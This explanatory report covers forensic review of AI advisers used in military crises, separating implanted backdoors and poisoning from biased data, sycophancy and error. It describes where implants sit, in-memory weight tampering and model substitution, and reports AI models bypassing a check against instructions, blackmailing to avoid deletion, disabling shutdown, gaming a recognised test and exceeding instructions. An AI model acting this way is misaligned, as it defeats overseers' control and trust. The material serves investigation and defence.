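# Telling implanted manipulation from honest error or bias in AI advice

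## The question and the rival explanations

Armed forces and ministries now ask AI systems for advice and act on it, sometimes within hours. If the advice leans one way throughout a crisis and the crisis ends badly, someone has to find out why. A foreign intelligence service, a supplier or an insider may have tampered with the system. The lean may also have come from the system's training data, from the way staff phrased their questions, or from a mistake. The advice can look much the same in all of these cases. Telling them apart draws on computer security, machine-learning research and accident investigation. It also takes careful wording, because what caused the lean and whether anyone intended it are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

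### The cargo ship of spring 2026

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN in September on a near miss of this kind. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept it. Two of CNN's four unnamed sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the material on board. They called the operation off. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

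Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* retells CNN's account. The analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence reporting from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence and produced the false identification. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other, and sent it out. Commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

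CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying or where it was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though the difference may be small. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". According to TechRadar's *It almost started a war*, it is also unclear what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the boarding, and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

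Press accounts call the episode an error, or a hallucination (a chatbot's confident statement of something untrue). There are decent grounds for that. The problem was familiar well before 2026: Fortune (2024) reported that the CIA's first chief technology officer thought such models best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend". One of CNN's sources said that hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The claim was also easy to believe. In April the US Navy seized an Iranian-flagged ship, the Touska, which the Pentagon said was carrying chemicals for ballistic missiles from China to Iran, as Pulse Nigeria's *US says seized Iranian ship was carrying Chinese chemicals* (2026) relates. (Whether that came before or after the near-boarding is not public.)

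The officials established that the statement about the cargo was false and that a chatbot had produced it, but neither fact explains why the chatbot produced it. A false document among the open-source material could have led to the same statement, and so could a question that hinted at the answer the analyst expected. There is no public sign of either, and error is still the best guess, based on how often chatbots err. A guess on that basis is probably good enough for an operation that officials stopped in time. If the boarding had gone ahead and people had died, both governments would have wanted to know a lot more about the chatbot.

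### Five explanations for a slant

A slant is a systematic lean in a model's advice, whatever its cause. Repeatedly overrating the same threat might be a slant, but a single wrong answer about one ship is not.

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds. The base model is the model as first supplied, and fine-tuning is further training that adapts it to a particular use, often at a different firm. A single AI adviser can therefore have several suppliers, and its users may not know all of them. For example, the CIA developed a tool called Osiris, which thousands of US analysts were using by 2024. It ran on models from several commercial providers, but the agency's technology chief would not tell Fortune which ones.

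Five explanations compete when advice leans. The military examples here are all hypothetical.

| Explanation | Meaning | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | Any change that someone makes to an AI system on purpose and in secret so that its advice serves someone's ends | An engineer in the pay of a rival state trains a naval adviser to rate that state's submarines as harmless |
| Biased training data | The material the model learned from gives too much weight to one view or outcome, without anyone having arranged it to mislead | An adviser learns from published war games, most of which end in fighting, and so overrates the chance of fighting |
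| Emergent misalignment | Broad bad behaviour that appears as an unintended side effect of narrow training | A firm fine-tunes a model to write deceptive radio traffic for exercises, and the model starts giving reckless advice about evacuating the wounded |
| Sycophancy | A model's tendency to tell users what they seem to believe or want | A commander asks how soon the enemy will attack, and the adviser supplies a date although nothing points to an attack |
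| Ordinary error | A mistake or technical fault with none of the above behind it | An adviser misreads a table of ship identifiers and reports a fishing fleet as a naval one |

Ordinary error can produce a consistent slant as well as one-off mistakes. In late February 2026 a US strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, traces the mistake to an analyst's note that never reached the people who needed it. The US had once classified the building as a naval facility. The analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the tool that held the flag had no link to the official target database. An AI adviser that reads from such a database will overrate the same sites every time. A reviewer who sees only its answers will see a consistent lean towards striking, even though the cause is a missing connection between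 two systems.

The categories also overlap. If someone deliberately adds slanted documents to a training set, the data are biased and the change is an implant. Fortune already listed adversaries who might "poison" models as a concern in 2024. Causes can also combine, so a review that looks for only one may stop too early. For example, a model trained on warlike material may show only a slight bias until a worried officer starts asking leading questions.

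### Where an implant can sit

The best-known kind of implant is the backdoor, which is hidden in a model's weights and takes effect only when a certain input or condition, called the trigger, is present. The resulting behaviour is called the payload. For example, an AI adviser might give sound advice for months until a question names a certain strait (the trigger), and then recommend moving forces forward (the payload). Acceptance tests that never mention the strait would miss this backdoor.

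Plenty of implants need no trigger, and many need no access to the weights. The places to look are these:

- The weights. Anyone who trains the model, or who can slip examples into its training data, can put an implant here, and it travels with every copy.
- Hidden instructions. Whoever runs the service usually places some text ahead of each question, out of the user's sight. One line telling the model to treat unclear naval movements as hostile can slant every answer, and the person who wrote it can delete it in seconds.
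- Retrieved documents. Many advisers search a collection of documents and add what they find to the question. An outsider who gets a false page into that collection never has to touch the model. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, raises the possibility that Chinese counterintelligence could use such tools to degrade the value of open-source information.
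- The hardware running the model, along with the software that drives it. A compromised server could alter answers on their way out, or quietly run a different model. The official copy of the weights would look perfectly clean.

Finding no manipulation in one of these places is therefore weak evidence about the others. The chatbot in the cargo-ship case drew on open-source material, so someone could have planted a document there, regardless of who built the model.

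How much a reviewer can find out depends on their access. Black-box access lets them only question the model, while white-box access also lets them inspect its weights and internal activity. The main tool with black-box access is the replay, which means running the recorded inputs through the model again, either unchanged or with one thing altered, such as the name of the opposing country. Reviewers who can also access the training data may try training-data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which training examples produced a given output.

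None of these tools gives a plain yes or no, so reviewers need to weigh each result. They can use the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is under one explanation than under another. For example, a slant might disappear when reviewers remove leading phrases from the questions. If that would happen in 60 of 100 cases of sycophancy and 20 of 100 cases of implant (made-up figures), the ratio is 3 in favour of sycophancy. This is some evidence of sycophancy, but an implant that reacts to leading phrases would produce the same result.

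### What caused it, and whether anyone meant it

To make a finding of cause, reviewers use logs, weights, data and test results to determine which part of the system or its training produced the slant. A finding of intent means concluding that a particular person or body meant the slant to occur, and for that reviewers look mostly at messages, orders, payments, and who had access on which day.

Reviewers may be able to show that a suspected source caused an adviser's slant, or that someone intended the slant, but not both. Tests may show that a few hundred examples in a fine-tuning set make an adviser overrate threats, without showing whether somebody chose them for that effect or collected them carelessly. Conversely, intercepted messages may prove that a foreign service tried to slant the adviser in just this way, while tests show that its attempt failed and a faulty database caused the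 slant.

An "implant" is something put there secretly and on purpose, so a reviewer who reports one is making a claim about intent, perhaps with evidence only about the machine. It is safer to describe the mechanism first (these examples, in this training set, have this effect) and to use the word only once there is evidence of purpose. The mechanism can provide some of that evidence, since a payload that is triggered by only one obscure phrase looks more like design than accident. It may still be unclear who designed it, because many people may have handled the training set.

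In a mixed case, a developer deliberately trains one behaviour and accidentally produces another as well. Suppose a contractor that also sells air-defence missiles secretly fine-tunes a ministry's adviser to recommend them, and the adviser does so. But the training examples all describe an air attack as imminent, and the adviser also begins to recommend striking first. The contractor never wanted that, and a war might well ruin it. The finding of cause is the same for both effects, since one round of fine-tuning produced them, but the contractor intended only the product recommendations. A report saying that the contractor implanted a bias and that the bias led to war would be badly misleading, even though both claims would be accurate, because it would imply that the contractor meant to cause the war.

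Two variants are harder to classify. A ministry may openly order an AI adviser that speaks bluntly and receive one that is reckless. Someone deliberately trained it to be blunt, but there was no secrecy and nobody intended the recklessness, so there is no implant. Or a developer may discover an accidental slant in its model that suits its interests, and keep quiet. The developer has changed nothing, so this is not an implant by the definition above either. But from the day of the discovery, the developer wants the slant to continue, so a finding of intent would need to include the date the intent began.

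These distinctions matter because the decisions that may follow a review require different findings. Retaliation against another state is a response to that state's choice, so it requires a finding of intent by the government, not just by a firm on its territory. Liability can require less, since a contractor that used a carelessly compiled dataset may owe compensation for harm it did not intend. A ministry needs the least to stop using an AI adviser, because it only has to show that the advice is slanted, not why. It would want to know the cause before buying a replacement, since the replacement might run on the same base model. The standard of proof also differs between the three decisions.

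### An invented case

In this invented case, State A's ministry uses an AI adviser for assessments in a crisis. A developer in State D supplied the base model, and a domestic contractor fine-tuned it for the ministry. During a twelve-day standoff with State B, the adviser gives 40 assessments, 28 of which (70%) recommend escalation. Staff follow several of these recommendations. The crisis leads to the sinking of a ship, and a review opens.

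The 70% escalation rate in this invented case may not be a slant at all. An adviser tossing a fair coin would recommend escalation 28 or more times out of 40 with a probability of about 0.8%, so pure chance of that sort is unlikely. But good advice need not split evenly, and if State B really was preparing to attack, 28 may have been about right. A high rate would not by itself suggest tampering either, because untouched models may also lean this way. Euronews (2026) mentions a preprint from King's College London in which AI chatbots almost always chose to threaten the use of nuclear weapons in a war game. The useful comparison is with what the original base model, an unrelated model or a group of competent officers would have recommended on the same 40 questions.

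The 40 assessments also may not be independent. If the adviser reads its own earlier output as background, a single mistake on the second day could have caused a dozen of the 28. Reviewers who count those as a dozen separate signs of a lean would badly overstate the evidence for it.

Several parties could have tampered with the adviser in the invented case. The developer in State D could have altered the base model, on its own account or under pressure from its government. The contractor could have altered the fine-tuning. Ministry staff who run the system could have changed the hidden instructions, a supplier could have compromised the servers, and State B or anyone else could have planted documents for the adviser to find. State B seems an odd suspect because it has little obvious reason to make its opponent more aggressive, unless it wanted to look like the victim. State D might gain from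 a quarrel between two rivals. These motives suggest where to look first, but they cannot show whether the weights were altered. Most of these people may still have access to the system when the review opens.

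## Securing the evidence before it is lost

When a review opens, the system under suspicion is often still in use. Staff keep adding files to its document collection, new log entries overwrite old ones, and the supplier may ship an update. In the invented case, anyone who tampered with State A's adviser could be deleting the traces before the reviewers get access. Reviewers therefore need to copy the evidence before interpreting it.

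### What to copy, and why

To reconstruct a piece of advice, a reviewer needs everything that went into it. For each of the 40 assessments in the invented case, that means:

- The exact prompts and hidden instructions. A summary will not do, because one leading word may have caused the slant. Nor will the finished report, which AI may have reworked, as in the cargo-ship case.
- The retrieved documents, in the version that the model received. If someone planted a page, it may already be gone from the live collection.
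- Tool results, meaning whatever came back when the adviser called another program, such as a ship-tracking database.
- The sampling settings. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then draws one, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely word, and a number called the seed fixes the random draws. Without them, a replay may differ from the original for no interesting reason.
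- The model version. A product name is not enough for a hosted service, since the provider may run several builds under one name.
- The weights on disk and, if possible, in the memory of the machine that ran the model. The two copies should match.
- The logs of who changed what, including edits to the hidden instructions, new weights, added documents and logins to the servers. The date of a change helps with the finding of cause, and the account that made it may help with the finding of intent.

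Reviewers should keep the weights themselves, because future methods may extract more information from them. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* describes a November 2026 report by the researcher Will Depue that weights can retain traces of the processor that generated their random starting values. He exactly reproduced 445 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting values on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, while an older chip gave a different result. His method also correctly identified the hardware for 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. Such evidence could contradict a supplier's account of how it built a model, though it would not expose an implant.

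### Hashes and chain of custody

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a sound method, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If reviewers hash the weights on the first day and give the hash to someone independent, anyone can repeat the calculation a year later to check whether the file has changed.

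Chain of custody is the record of who held each piece of evidence, when they passed it on and what they did with it. For a model, this record should begin long before the incident. *Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes in it the transfers during training, distribution, deployment and updates.

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not that the file was sound at that point. *BadEngram* (2026) presents a backdoor attack on models with an added memory component, along with a tool for detecting altered model files. The developer lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list. Before the model loads, the tool checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and rejects the model if any file is missing, extra or altered. In a test on a full production model, it accepted the original and rejected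 the attacked copy, flagging exactly the six blocks of weights that the attack had changed. A check on the memory table alone would have missed the attack, which left that table untouched. The tool cannot catch a model that was malicious when the developer signed it, a compromise of the signing system, or tampering after the check.

### A procedure in four phases

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, August 2026) proposes a procedure for investigating AI systems after an incident and applies it to a made-up example. A financial firm's AI assistant, supplied by an outside provider, steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The provider investigates with white-box access and a regulator with black-box access. The firm has grey-box access, meaning it holds the logs, prompts, documents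 and settings but not the weights or training data. A ministry that rents its AI adviser would be in the firm's position.

Investigators start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine layers of evidence, starting with the processors' working memory, which the next request may overwrite. The full text the model was given when it answered, traffic to and from its tools, and the server's ordinary memory come next. Logs, the document collection and the system's saved records of its own actions last longer, and the weights and training data last longest. The short-lived layers usually survive only if someone set up recording before the incident. The durable layers often explain the most, but the supplier tends to hold them, so the organisation that first notices the harm may struggle to explain it.

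Preserving the evidence means hashing files that stay the same and taking dated snapshots of those that change. In the example, the provider signs its weights and fine-tuning data, and the firm freezes its document collection. The regulator keeps transcripts and version names, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. These records lack what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an answer and the exact model, settings and documents behind it.

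During analysis, investigators compare possible causes, including the possibility that there was no attack. The provider traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The firm finds that the suspicious document in its collection does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The regulator can show that the harm was systematic but cannot tell whether it came from the model or its inputs. The final report assigns confidence based on how much access each party had, with high confidence in the poisoned fine-tuning, medium in the firm's reconstruction and low in the regulator's observations.

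That grading could mislead in a case of suspected sabotage. The provider in the example is a helpful witness, but in the invented case of State A, the developer and the contractor hold the best evidence and are also suspects. Their white-box findings deserve little weight until someone independent repeats them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the internal techniques as indicators rather than proof and call their workflow "a first scaffold, not a validated standard".

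Applied to a slanted adviser, the three levels of access allow roughly this:

| Access | What a reviewer can establish | What a reviewer cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Whether the recorded answers lean one way, and whether the service leans the same way today | Whether today's model is the one that gave the advice; whether the slant comes from the weights, hidden instructions or documents |
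| Grey-box | What text reached the model; whether the slant persists without a certain document or instruction; who changed the settings, if logs exist | What the weights and training data contain; whether a remaining slant came from the base model or the fine-tuning |
| White-box | Whether the stored weights match the delivered ones; how fine-tuning changed the base model; which training examples probably contributed | Whether the running copy matched the stored one, unless someone captured it; whether anyone intended the slant, from the weights alone |

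Real access is often patchier than this. A reviewer may have the weights but no training data, or logs with the hidden instructions missing.

### Evidence outside the model

In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (November 2026) catalogue the traces that AI systems leave behind at seven stages: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration, deployment, and use. The stages have no fixed order, because developers skip and revisit them, and investigators should search all seven regardless of where they think the crime occurred. In a suspected case of tampering, reviewers would therefore ask for hosting contracts, records of payments to data brokers, and copies of the model saved partway through training. Old test results may show when a slant first appeared. If reviewers cannot access the model, the provider's usage and billing records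 may be the only evidence left.

Staeves and colleagues recommend starting with ordinary documents and analysing the model itself only as a last resort, since they know of no reliable method for doing so. Reviewers can still copy the most volatile evidence first, as long as they don't read it in the same order. For example, they may need to save processor memory before anything else, even if they can't interpret it until the end of the review.

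The researchers tried the catalogue on the public files from the US investigation of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. They found 30 relevant items, many of them ordinary company policies, such as rules on phones, drug tests and driving hours. This one case shows that the catalogue is usable, but not that it is complete. Deliberate destruction of evidence is also outside its scope, which is a serious gap if the suspect is a saboteur. The researchers caution that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property on purpose.

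### Was the model that ran the model that was delivered?

Where the reviewers should look next depends on the answer. If State A's ministry ran a model different from the one it received, they should concentrate on the servers and the people who could reach them. If it ran the delivered model, the slant came from the weights as supplied or from the model's inputs during the crisis.

Staeves and colleagues think that established techniques can show whether someone replaced a model during deployment. That seems right for a swapped file. In the invented case, reviewers would hash the ministry's file and compare it with the contractor's record of what it delivered. The developer's hash of the base model would not help, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification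 for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). That delay may deter an operator who restarts often, but it is trivial for a review. A mismatch may be innocent, since operators often compress models to fit their hardware. Reviewers can repeat the compression on the contractor's copy and check whether the result matches the ministry's file.

A match does not verify the copy in memory, which produces the answers. In October 2026 Eclypsium, a security firm in Portland, Oregon, demonstrated that an attacker could alter this copy remotely. According to CNN's report, carried by Scripps News, the researchers vastly increased the probability that a model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The researchers said that the attack took less than a minute and that the user would have noticed nothing. CNN did not name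 the model or give the probabilities before and after the attack.

The attacker needs access to a network that reaches certain components of the data centre, and some protections must be off. Nvidia, whose platform the researchers used, told CNN that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium also has a commercial interest in the threat. In a June press release, it advertised a product that monitors the integrity of AI data-centre hardware (Eclypsium, 2025), and in December it announced that it had joined Nvidia's Inception programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025).

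Still, two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Earlier academic work also altered weights in memory. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes a 2025 attack on the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor. The attack damaged the model's accuracy but did not steer its answers. Steering them is presumably harder, and most of the public evidence that it works comes from Eclypsium.

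If someone had altered the weights of State A's adviser only in the server's memory, the file on disk would have matched the contractor's hash before, during and after the standoff. The next restart would have erased the altered copy by reloading the clean weights. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking a model when it loads does not guarantee its integrity while it runs. The design it presents checks the data continuously as the chip reads it, and added 0.41% to the running time in a test on a small model. But the design offers no protection against a model that was already malicious when its owner approved it, and State A would have needed to install it before the crisis.

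Reviewers who suspect tampering in memory should copy the memory before anyone restarts the machine. If the machine has already been restarted, they can check who had access to the servers' management network and run a clean copy of the model on the recorded inputs. If the slant disappears, something about the original run was different, although it may only have been an unrecorded setting.

With a hosted model, there may be no file to compare. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether an outsider can tell which model a provider is really running. They trained text classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of compressed versions of the same models, but accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When asked about themselves,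 the models could often name their developer, but questions about technical details such as size succeeded less than 5% of the time, and one hidden instruction could make a model claim to be a competitor's model. A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and route only those to the genuine model.

The probabilities a model assigns to each word are better evidence, if the provider discloses them and the reviewer has a reference copy. Hardware that certifies what it is running could give stronger proof, but the provider has to adopt it. The problem was still unsolved in October 2026, when *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* noted that many verification methods assume access that users of hosted services do not have.

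Even proof of a substitution would not prove sabotage. Cai and colleagues note that providers may switch to a cheaper version to save money or reroute requests when demand is high. Rerouting is likely in a crisis where a whole ministry is questioning the adviser at once.

### What makes a replay impossible

Providers update and retire hosted models, sometimes without telling anyone. Reviewers should ask the provider on the first day to keep the build that was in service and its settings. Without that build, they can only test a successor, and if the successor lacks the slant, they will learn very little about the old model.

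Live data sources cause a similar problem, because an adviser that read ship positions and news reports during the standoff cannot read them again as they stood on the fourth day. Reviewers can instead feed the original tool results back to the model, but only if the system saved them. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect to help investigators. But the Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so a defence ministry would have to require logging in its contracts.

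Classified inputs may be the hardest obstacle. In the invented case, the ministry holds the 40 questions but may not be able to inspect the weights. The developer in State D can inspect the base model, but State A will not want to show it secret intelligence, particularly while the developer is a suspect. The ministry could send a sanitised version with place and source names changed, but if one of the original names triggered a backdoor, the model would behave normally in the test. It would be better to run the original questions on a copy of the weights inside the ministry's secure facility, with security-cleared reviewers and under terms that protect the supplier's trade secrets. The supplier is more likely to agree to this while it is bidding for the contract than after a ship has sunk.

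## Replaying the advice to test for error and sycophancy

With the recorded inputs and the copy of the model that gave the advice, reviewers can rerun the model and test one explanation at a time. They should start with the possibility that nothing was wrong with the advice.

### Was the advice skewed at all?

A bad outcome does not prove bad advice, and reviewers who know how the crisis ended will struggle to judge the advice fairly. In the invented case, the comparison with competent officers works best if the officers get the same background material as the adviser and don't know the ending. Everyone in State A will have heard about the ship, so the reviewers would have to disguise names and places. The graders should see the officers' and adviser's answers mixed together, without knowing which is which.

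The reviewers must also decide what counts as escalation before grading. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) offers one scheme, in which any use of force counts as escalatory, while threats, shows of force and cyber operations form a middle category in scenarios with three options. In the invented case, the 70% escalation rate could fall substantially if the adviser mostly recommended shows of force and the reviewers put those in the middle category.

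The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the data firm Scale AI built the benchmark, which covers seven models from 2024. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and the researchers varied the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. All seven models treated countries differently to some degree, and often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom. There is no suggestion that anyone tampered with the models. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the models' answers with, so the results can't establish which models are too warlike.

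Newer models can be very aggressive when they play a leader instead of advising one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. (This is the King's College London war game that Euronews reported.) On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

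| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the games, but this is less dramatic than it sounds because signalling includes alerts and posturing. The rates of tactical use are more striking. The figures for strategic war rest on three cases. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

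These models were playing to win, and no humans played the same games for comparison. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario, and Rivera and colleagues (2024), who found that several earlier models tended to escalate. Jensen and colleagues, however, cite a war game in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation. A rate of 70% from an untouched model would therefore not be very surprising, but a reviewer can't use these studies to predict the rate for one adviser on 40 particular questions.

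Payne's results also suggest that a deadline in the question could make an AI adviser more aggressive without anyone having tampered with it. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have contributed. Staff in a crisis often write deadlines into their questions. Reviewers can easily test for this effect by deleting the deadlines, replaying the questions and checking whether the advice becomes less aggressive.

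### Comparison with other models

Reviewers can also run the questions on other models. If unrelated models recommend escalation about as often as the adviser did, the tendency probably comes from something they share, such as similar training data or the wording of the questions. If only the adviser favors escalation, the cause is more likely specific to it. Comparing the adviser with its original base model is often most informative, because any difference must come from the fine-tuning or the system around the model.

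Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, turned this idea into a procedure called RAVEN, which needs only black-box access. It collects six answers to each question from each model and groups together the answers that mean the same thing. It then calculates how varied they are:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. $H$ is 0 if all six answers mean the same and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two positions. RAVEN gives a model a high suspicion score, up to 100, when its answers are nearly all alike and disagree with those of the other models.

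To test the procedure, the researchers fine-tuned four models to be hostile to a public figure, using 100 negative question-and-answer pairs about him and 100 ordinary pairs on other subjects. Their average suspicion scores ranged from 86.5 to 91.7. But RAVEN also found anomalies in ordinary models on 9 of 12 sensitive topics, and the worst cases scored between 85 and 100. GPT-4o, for example, scored 100 for insisting that a middle-ground climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets averages against the highest single scores, but a high score is still poor evidence of tampering if an ordinary quirk can produce one. Min and colleagues call both kinds of anomaly "semantic backdoors" and note that one may arise inadvertently from biased data.

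RAVEN can also miss manipulation that affects every model it compares. When every model showed the same bias, the researchers attributed it to the training data or to society. That is a sensible default, but someone may have planted the bias. If a foreign service filled the public internet with documents that exaggerate a rival's hostility, several developers might collect them, and all their models would show the same bias. Models that share a base model, or that learned from each other's output, would also agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. In the invented case, a comparison model built on the same State D base model could make a tampered adviser look normal.

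An implant could also push in a direction most models already lean slightly. The adviser would then differ from other models only in how strongly it leans, and reviewers would need many replays to notice.

### Reading the reasoning, then changing one thing

In 2026, researchers began to publish methods for finding out why a model did something alarming, a practice called model forensics. *Model Incrimination* sets out a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and form hypotheses about what caused the behaviour. They then test each hypothesis by changing something in the prompt or environment and running the model again. The written reasoning can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it on its own, because a model may act on factors it never mentions. Since nobody knows the true cause in such cases,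 the standard of evidence is agreement among several independent experiments.

*How to design environments for understanding model motives* describes experiments to test whether a model knowingly went against its user's wishes or made a mistake. The distinction matters because a model that weakens its own monitoring out of confusion calls for a very different response from one that does so strategically. These experiments examine the model's intent, not that of a person who may have tampered with it, but they can also help establish what caused the behavior.

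A companion article, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, describes how the protocol worked on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers gave it a small programming job that included adding an automatic check for one kind of error and then saving the work. The existing code was full of these errors, so the check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix them all or bypass the check against its instructions, and it bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

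This suggested what the researchers call laziness. If so, the model should cheat less when it has fewer errors to fix, and its cheating rate did fall smoothly as they removed errors. If Kimi had instead misunderstood the job, then when asked about the situation as an outsider, it should sometimes have said that the errors ought to stay, but it never did. The researchers then tested whether it knew that its user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, expecting a model with something to hide to choose a narrow review more often after cheating. They found no sign of this. They concluded that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they cautioned that Kimi may have recognised the test, misunderstood it or been unwilling to cover its tracks.

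The article also lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have a benign explanation. Three of them are close to what a military review might meet:

- Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers fed it defamatory material about its developer, Anthropic. It had apparently taken the material for an attack hidden in the search results, which its training had taught it to ignore.
- Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. One sentence in the prompt had told it to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. Without that sentence, the rate was 18%.
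- Several models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems. The instructions left it unclear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first, and the behaviour disappeared once the researchers made this clear.

The list was compiled to make a point, so it cannot show how often alarming behaviour is harmless. A blackmail rate of 18% is also still concerning. But the list does show how much a single sentence can change a model's behaviour, and an AI adviser's hidden instructions could contain such a sentence.

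The article's central warning is that "behavior underdetermines motivation", meaning that many different motives fit the same act. The cause of slanted advice is similarly hard to infer from the advice alone. Escalatory advice could come from an implant, a nervous analyst or an old database, but each explanation implies that something different would change the advice. To test for ordinary error, reviewers can correct one suspect record, such as a misclassified building, and replay the questions that relied on it. They can also remove one retrieved document or one line of the hidden instructions and replay the questions.

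Changing one factor at a time can miss factors that matter. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors for a company whose main client, according to a file that the model also read, used its product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model went beyond its instructions and raised concerns in the email. Removing the ethical content cut this rate to 35%, while most other single changes shifted it by about 10 points or less. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but after they had removed several other factors, the same change lowered the rate from 18% to 13%. A reviewer who had changed only the country would have concluded that it was irrelevant.

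*If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns about such interactions and about two other pitfalls, both of which could arise when reviewers rename a country. The change may be incomplete. If reviewers rename State B but leave its capital or ships in the documents, the model may still recognise it. The change may also have side effects, since a new name brings a different history, different alliances and a different distance from the border.

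### When the model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness means a model infers that someone is testing it for a particular property and adjusts its behaviour. Aditya and Gerson distinguish it from simulation awareness, where the model only notices that its surroundings seem artificial. Simulation awareness is less of a problem, because a model that does not know what the test is for has no clear way to game it. In their experiment, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it raised concerns at about the same rate in those runs as in the others. This suggests simulation awareness, but it does not rule out that the model recognised the test in other runs without saying so.

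The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, but in one case from the list of benign explanations, Gemini models recognised what a scenario was testing for and deliberately did the forbidden thing.

Recorded questions from real advice look authentic because they are real, whereas the model may recognize that a scenario researchers wrote from scratch is invented. Each edit to the recorded questions reduces this advantage. If reviewers replace a country's name but the dates, ship names and place names no longer fit together, the model may treat the whole crisis as fiction.

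### Anthropic's review of its own incidents

Anthropic used many of these methods on real incidents in 2026. In four cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July the company said the models appeared to have attacked because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

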